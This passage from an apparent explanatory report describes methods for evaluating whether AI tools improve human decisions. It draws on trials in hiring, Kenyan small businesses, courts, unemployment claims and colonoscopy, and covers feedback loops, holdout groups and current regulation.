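This calculation assumes that the interview affects whether people stay only by changing who gets an offer, which is doubtful. Interviewers also describe the job and answer questions, so a clearer explanation could make people more likely to turn up. In both groups, 82% of those who started were still there a month later, so the gain came from more people starting. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary by one author's university, states that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never showed up.

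Recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed and gave them higher scores. In the other group, recruiters rated their own interviews, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Whether applicants started work and stayed a month is better evidence because it depends less on the recruiter's opinion. The company had a steady supply of vacancies, so an offer to one applicant seldom took a job away from another.

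Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They had lower test scores than those who picked a person, so comparing these two groups would have made the AI look worse than it was. The main comparison avoids this problem by using applicants who were randomly assigned an interviewer. It includes everyone assigned to the AI, even the 5% who ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine and the 7% who had technical trouble.

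Nearly half of the company's recruiters had predicted that people interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13% had predicted they would be more likely to. One month is a short time in which to judge a hire, but the newer version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. One of the two researchers took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

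### Business advice in Kenya

Few small business owners can tell whether a price change was a good idea, because sales move for many other reasons. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a WhatsApp assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half received business guides so that both groups were offered some help, but hardly anyone mentioned using the guides.

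To reduce noise, the researchers asked about revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began. If businesses' results in any two surveys had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate from all seven surveys would have a quarter of the variance that a single follow-up survey would give. A single survey would need four times as many businesses to be as precise.

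On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimate was 0.05 standard deviations or −0.01, depending on how the researchers capped extreme values, and the interval around the larger figure ran from −0.06 to 0.16. But the average concealed a split:

| Performance before the trial | Effect of access (standard deviations) | Approximate change in revenue and profit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
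| Below the median | −0.09 | −8% | 0.007 |
| Above the median | +0.19 | +15% | 0.07 |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse and that stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%."

Splitting a sample after a null result often produces false findings, but these researchers had planned this split in advance. They had also planned splits by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, which showed nothing. The gap between weaker and stronger businesses had a p-value of 0.013. If there were no real differences, at least one of three splits would have a p-value that low in about one trial in 25, so the finding deserves some confidence.

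Stronger and weaker businesses asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they used it differently. Weaker businesses with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than weaker businesses without it. Stronger ones described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis of what the owners wrote, so it is less certain than the split in results. The split also differs from earlier experiments on narrower tasks, where the weakest workers usually gained most from AI.

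The owners reported their own figures, and two months may be too short to judge a price cut. Still, an organization that measured only the average would have concluded that the assistant was harmless. To detect harm to some users, it needs a record of each person's performance from before the rollout.

### Forecasts that can be scored

A company that makes two acquisitions a year can't run any of these trials. It can, however, write down what it expects. Before deciding, the team lists statements that will turn out true or false by a set date and gives each a probability. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between those probabilities and what happened:

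Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In this invented example, a team makes its forecasts for an acquisition, then makes them again after consulting a tool:

| Statement | Team alone | Team with the tool | Happened? | Score alone | Score with the tool |
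|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief engineer stays for a year | 80% | 60% | No | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| First-year sales exceed $10 million | 70% | 55% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| The regulator approves within six months | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Integration stays within budget | 60% | 30% | No | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The team alone did worse than a coin toss, and the tool helped. But if the engineer had stayed, the averages would have been 0.13 and 0.12, and the tool's advantage would have almost disappeared.

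People get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by answering 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 by answering 90% to sound decisive (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81).

The main difficulty is that detecting an improvement takes many forecasts. Suppose events happen 75% of the time, the tool correctly gives 75%, and the unaided team always answers 60%. The team's error is large and consistent, yet the expected gap in the score is only 0.15², or about 0.02, while the gap on a single forecast varies by about 0.13 through chance. By the usual formula for 80% power, the company needs about 260 forecasts to detect the difference. At two acquisitions a year with ten statements each, this would take 13 years, and longer in practice, because the outcomes of statements about the same deal tend to be correlated.

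Forecasts can still be useful much sooner if the company pools them across all departments, including routine forecasts about delivery dates and budgets. The pooled score tests whether the tool improves people's forecasting in general, but the company has to assume that any improvement carries over to acquisitions.

Selective labels are also a problem here, because forecasts about how a deal will go can be scored only if the company makes the deal. Some forecasts should therefore cover events that can be checked whether or not the deal happens, such as whether the target's largest customer renews its contract. People can also make their own forecasts come true, for instance by postponing work to stay within a budget. And good forecasts don't guarantee a good decision, because a board can predict every consequence of a purchase correctly and still want the wrong thing.

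### Deciding the same past case twice

An organization with too few new decisions to study can reuse old ones. It gives two teams the file as it stood on the day of each decision, and one team decides with the AI tool while the other decides without it. Because both teams judge the same cases, differences between cases don't distort the comparison, as in the Nigerian study of health workers. Differences between the teams still can, so each team should use the tool on a different half of the cases and work without it on the rest. Even then, two teams are too few to separate the tool's effect from the chance that it suits one team better.

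Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomized trial with the Colorado state agency that handles unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The researchers built a language-model tool that suggests topics and drafts those questions. Adjudicators worked on real past claims with or without the tool, and the agency's quality reviewers rated the results.

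The questions written with the AI were much better than those in the historical record, and the adjudicators liked the tool. But adjudicators who worked on the test cases without the tool did just as well and worked just as fast. People probably took more care in the test than in the original cases because they were away from the backlog and knew someone would rate their work. If the agency had compared the tool only with its archive, it would have credited the tool with the effect of being in a study. The tool may have made adjudicators more consistent with one another, which would matter to claimants whose result depends on who reads their file.

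The same care can also make a test underestimate a tool's value. A tool that adds nothing for an unhurried adjudicator might help one with forty claims waiting, and a test on old cases won't show that benefit.

Testing language models on old cases carries a further risk, because their training data may include the outcomes, for example in news reports, court records or memoirs about a well-known merger or policy. Suppose a model picks the better option in 60% of new cases, but the outcomes of 30% of the test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 72% (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%), and a team that relies on it will also look better than it should.

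Removing names from the file helps less than it seems to, since the size of a deal, its year and its industry can identify it. There are better precautions:

- *Use cases that ended after the model's training data did,* and turn off its access to the web. The supply shrinks each time the vendor releases a newer model, so the organization should save the complete file of every major decision on the day it makes it.
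- *Use confidential cases,* after checking that the vendor didn't train on the organization's own documents. A model trained on past claims, as Colorado's was, needs a test on claims left out of its training.
- *Compare older cases with recent ones.* If the model does much better on cases from before its training ended, it probably remembers some of them.

People remember cases too, so nobody who knows how a case ended should be on either team.

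Hypothetical cases have no real outcome that could already be known, and researchers can vary them one fact at a time. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier experiment had put to 31 American federal judges. The versions varied in whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, which is legally irrelevant but had influenced the judges. This design can detect one kind of error without outcome data, since a decision that changes with an irrelevant fact must be wrong in at least one version. However, Posner and Saran tested the model alone, so the result doesn't show what judges would do with its advice. The earlier experiment was also public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on it.

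### Rating the reasoning

The last option is a blind re-review, in which a panel rates the written case for each decision and returns its ratings within days. The panel might score whether the team considered real alternatives, stated what it was unsure of and used the evidence correctly.

Reviewers will disagree, as in any re-review, and with few decisions their disagreements may not average out. Suppose the panel compares an assisted and an unassisted memo for each of ten decisions and prefers the assisted one eight times. A tool that made no difference would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The assisted memos would need at least nine wins out of ten to pass the usual 5% threshold.

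Polished prose is a bigger danger, since language models are good at producing it. In the trial described in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), human evaluators rated answers 17% higher when staff used generative AI to work with documents. On a data analysis task, staff who used AI scored 12% lower. A panel that reads a memo without checking its figures could easily reward the polish and miss errors in the analysis. At least one panel member should recalculate the figures.

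In a much larger test, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. They gave 1,197 judges JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that searches Pakistani laws and rulings, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT logged in about 56 times each, compared with about 10 for those given the chatbot and the general course.

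Court records exist only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and its training early. A district where a fifth of the judges had early access resolved 6.3% more cases a year. This effect is surprisingly large, because if those judges account for the whole rise, they must have resolved about 30% more cases each while opening the chatbot only once or twice a week. Colleagues may have picked up some of their methods, but it seems more likely that the estimate is too high.

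It is harder to know whether the judges decided well. The rate of appeals barely changed, but litigants weigh the cost of an appeal as well as the merits of the ruling, and it will take years to learn how many rulings higher courts reverse. The researchers therefore had a GPT model compare rulings that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later ruling better in 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers read a sample blind, and their ratings matched the model's about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they matched each other's (73%). This makes the model's ratings more credible as a measure of writing. But judges with the tool had let it draft some of the text, so a GPT model was partly rating GPT's prose, and the lawyers couldn't check the rulings against what happened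 in court.

The comparison group also has a flaw. Figures in the AEA RCT Registry imply that every judge without the tool came from a second intake in October 2024, while 979 of those with it came from the first, and the two intakes may differ. Mehmood and colleagues found similar but less precise results when they compared each wave separately.

Few governments can enroll half of their country's trial judges in a study. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a planned trial in Sri Lanka of whether a language model helps officials use research when they make economic policy. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the trial will have 94 officials and can reliably detect only an effect of 0.58 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which would still be a useful improvement, would take about 390 officials in each group. Ministries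 that can't find that many could test the same tool on the same cases and pool their ratings.

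## Measuring after the tool is in general use

An organization loses its comparison group as soon as it gives everyone the tool, as Dane County did four years before the results of its trial came out. It still needs to know whether the tool helps, because effects can fade, as they did in Kentucky. It is left with a growing record of decisions made with the tool, including how often the tool's warnings came true. That record is easy to turn into a dashboard, but it can make an effective tool look ineffective.

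### When a correct warning looks wrong

Suppose a hospital's tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would come to harm if nobody acted. Staff act on the warnings and prevent 30 of the 40 harms. Another 20 patients whom the tool didn't flag also come to harm.

| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Staff act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who come to harm | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
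| Other patients who come to harm | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Warnings that came true | 40% | 10% |
| Share of harmed patients whom the tool had flagged | 67% | 33% |
| All patients who come to harm | 60 | 30 |

The tool has halved the harm, but its warnings now come true a quarter as often as before. Of the 90 apparent false alarms, 30 are warnings that helped prevent harm, and the outcome records don't show which ones.

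Retraining the model on these records makes things worse because patients like the 100 have only a 10% risk in the new data. If the hospital flags only people above 15%, the retrained version will not flag them, staff will stop acting, and the number harmed will go back up to 60. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe such a model as a victim of its own success in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). In a simulation summarized in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining on data that its own use had changed. One tool's use can also reduce another's specificity. A death model built after a kidney-injury model had come into use lost 8% to 15%.

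Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of an emergency admission. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, the score's developers had to build its fourth version while doctors could already see scores from the third and act on them.

A harmful tool can look accurate in the same way. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses a scarce life-support treatment to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a group of transplant patients with failing lungs, so they don't get the treatment and die. Retraining on those deaths lowers the prediction to 0%, and nobody finds out that the treatment had become good enough to save some of them.

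van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that this can happen without extreme assumptions. In their example, a cancer center wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy, so it reserves treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, and the model ranks patients by survival even better than before.

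A fall in accuracy can be good or bad news, depending on what the organization did before. If it used to treat nobody and now treats the people at highest risk, a fall means that treatment is helping and a rise means that it is doing harm. If it used to treat everyone and now treats only those at highest risk, the reverse holds. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted percentages match the outcomes both before and after adoption, the model has not changed those outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions. Their proofs cover a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a uniform earlier policy. The proofs and the simulation can't show how often this problem occurs with real tools, but they are reason enough not to judge a tool by its accuracy after adoption.

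Recording whether staff acted on each warning helps explain a drop in accuracy, but it doesn't show how many flagged patients would have come to harm without treatment. The flagged patients whom staff didn't treat are not a fair sample, because staff had a reason to leave them alone. Suppose staff in the example treated 75 of the 100 and left the 25 who looked safest, of whom 5 came to harm. An evaluator who used those 25 would conclude that 20% of flagged patients were in danger, when the true figure was 40%.

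### Keeping a comparison group

The remedy is a *holdout*, a randomly chosen share of cases that the organization keeps deciding without the tool after adoption. The holdout can be much smaller than half of all cases, but the measurement then takes longer. The clinic in the earlier example, whose tool cuts bad outcomes from 2.0% to 1.6%, needed 17,300 patients in each of two equal groups. With a 10% holdout it would need about 105,000 patients in total, of whom about 10,500 would go without the tool. If experts judge the decisions instead, they can review equal numbers from the two groups, so 28,000 cases are enough for a 10% holdout to provide the 2,800 decisions needed.

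Random withholding suits tools that issue no alert in most cases. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, software randomly assigned hospital patients with kidney injury who were taking certain medicines to one of two groups. For half of them, a warning popped up when a clinician opened the ordering screen. For the rest, the system logged the alert without showing it. Because the log identifies every patient who would have triggered a warning, the analysis can leave out the many patients for whom the tool made no difference.

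A periodic switch-off turns the tool off for everyone at once. According to *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, one hospital showed its staff AI readings of heart tracings on alternate days. The analysis treated each day as a cluster and adjusted for the hour, the weekday and how crowded the department was. Strict alternation gives each weekday one day with the tool and one without it every two weeks. But staff who know that tomorrow is an AI day can put off a hard case, so it's safer to choose the AI days at random and announce each day's status that morning.

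All of these comparisons use staff who are accustomed to the tool. They may have learned from it, like the commissioner in Dane County who got better at guessing the score, or they may have come to rely on it. A holdout therefore measures what the organization would lose by switching the tool off today. That is the right measure for deciding whether to renew a contract, but it can differ from what the organization gained by adopting the tool.

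### The ethical objection

Once an organization believes that a tool works, withholding it from a random holdout group looks like knowingly giving those people worse service. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) concedes that holdouts appear "ethically tenuous," but argues that a holdout limits the harm to the people in it. Without one, any updated score will be wrong to some degree for everybody.

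They estimate the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, it is 10,271. By their rounded figures, going without the score would lead to very roughly 17 extra cases among the women in the holdout, out of about 8,200 cases overall, and everyone else would get a sound new score. This size is meant for retraining the score, however. By the same figures, it would give only about a one-in-five chance of showing that using the score still prevents pre-eclampsia, so an organization that also wants to evaluate the tool needs a larger holdout.

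Another reply is that nobody knows whether most routine programs work. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019), in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, list programs that their hospital system, NYU Langone Health, had been running on the assumption that they worked, including millions of computer alerts and about 19,000 phone calls a year to discharged patients. They argue for testing such programs in randomized trials. Horwitz told NYU Langone Health that these tests don't deprive patients of effective care. This argument is persuasive for phone calls of unknown value, but not for an alert that good trials had shown to save lives.

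The price of an answer also depends on the measure. These figures assume equal groups and the usual 80% power:

| What the comparison has to detect | Cases without the tool | Bad outcomes the tool would have prevented among them |
|---|---|---|
| Harm among flagged patients, 40% against 10% | 30 | 9 |
| Bad outcomes among all the clinic's patients, 2.0% against 1.6% | 17,300 | 69 |
| Wrong decisions in the same clinic, judged by blind re-review | 2,800 | 11 |

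Counting rare outcomes harms the most patients and costs the most money. The test in the first row is cheap because the effect is enormous, but nine preventable harms may still be too many. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that an organization unwilling to leave even one person without the score has to do without a holdout and use a worse score. The milder options are to withhold the tool only in borderline cases, where it probably matters least, or to compare cases just above and just below the alert threshold, as researchers did with Virginia's sentencing score.

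Organizations often switch a tool on and off without asking each person's consent. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a reporting standard, quotes an alert trial whose researchers justified not seeking consent by saying that the alert only supplemented standard care, required no response, and was unlikely to do harm. This argument is weaker for removing a tool that staff now rely on, because the old standard of care may no longer exist.

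### When people lose the habit of working without it

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from four colonoscopy centers in Poland. In late 2021 they installed software that marks possible growths on the screen and turns on or off automatically depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each center's first 100 colonoscopies after installation. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

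| | Patients | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the installation | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This matters for measurement because a holdout would show that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, although detection with AI was 3.1 points below the doctors' own earlier rate (third row). Either of these smaller gaps could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline may have inflated the benefits in earlier trials, if the doctors also worked with AI on other days. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether each trial's comparison doctors had used AI.

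The study's weak point is that a lot changed at once. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths whether or not they use AI. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

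Zhou notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped test whether they were rushing. The patients also had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and a larger share were men. Adjusting for age and sex left the result about the same, but no adjustment can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a caseload that jumped in the same weeks. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) per procedure did not change.

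A Norwegian trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% at the start, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, although three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

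Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be a habit that wears off. The results may also conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about 5 points, which is well inside the Polish interval. A Japanese study also found that detection without AI held steady. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls this a reassuring signal. But the study ran for three years, so doctors could have improved for other reasons.

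In a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost unaided skill only in the Polish study, which its researchers describe as hypothesis-generating. That evidence is too weak to conclude that AI erodes expertise, but it makes checking worthwhile. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular practice with the AI off. A hospital that chooses the AI-off days at random can also use them as its comparison group. To interpret any result, it needs to know unaided performance before adoption, unaided performance now, and performance with the tool.

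### When the tool changes

Trials take years, and vendors may update a tool several times a year, so even a quick trial like Penda's can be about an outdated model by the time its results are published.

A trial measures a model's advice together with the way people respond to it. If a new version gives the same kind of advice to the same staff at the same moment, the old result is fair evidence about the direction of the effect. That evidence is much weaker if the new version alerts more often, makes mistakes that staff haven't learned to catch, or is more persuasive. Suppose the old version is wrong in 10% of cases and staff catch half of its mistakes, so 5% of decisions end up wrong. The new version is wrong in only 7% of cases, but staff catch only a fifth of its mistakes because it is more fluent, so 5.6% of decisions end up wrong even though the model is more accurate.

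Developers' guidance concentrates on the model. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, asks them to repeat every pre-deployment test whenever they refine a model. *High Time for Pathology AI* asks for a record of each version, thresholds for suspending the tool, and a plan for returning to the previous version. It also advises finding the cause of a drop in performance before retraining, which is important if the cause may be that staff are preventing the harm. An organization can add some small tests of its own decisions:

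- *Run both versions on the same stored cases.* If they differ on 300 of 10,000, experts need to review only those 300. If they prefer the new advice in 180 and the old in 120, the advice has improved in a net 60 cases, or 0.6%. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 2,000 tries.
- *Give half of the staff the new version and half the old one for a few weeks.* Nobody goes without a tool, so most of the ethical objection disappears.
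- *Plant cases in which the tool gives bad advice,* and count how often staff catch it with each version.
- *Keep one fixed point of comparison.* If every update may be up to 2 points worse than the version before it, the fifth could be 10 points worse than the version the trial tested, and each would have passed.

### What public rules ask for

Official rules mostly concern the tool rather than the decisions made with it. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor its performance and possible harms, train the people who use it and keep a human accountable. The impact assessment must state the expected benefit and support it with metrics or qualitative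 analysis. This is the closest the memorandum comes to evaluating decisions, and it doesn't require comparing them with decisions made without the system. For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer describe planned updates in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan", so that it doesn't need a new application for each one.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, courts and medicine, to collect and analyze performance data throughout the systems' use. Organizations that use these systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee them and report serious incidents. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such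 as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A provider can meet the monitoring duty with accuracy figures, even though a successful tool distorts those figures by changing the outcomes it predicts.

The United Kingdom's guidance comes closest to addressing whether decisions improved. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, published in December 2024 as a supplement to the Magenta Book, the government's evaluation manual, explains to departments how to measure an AI tool's effect against what would have happened without it, by randomized trial where possible. But it is advice, not law, and none of the three requires an organization to show that its people make better decisions with the tool than without it.
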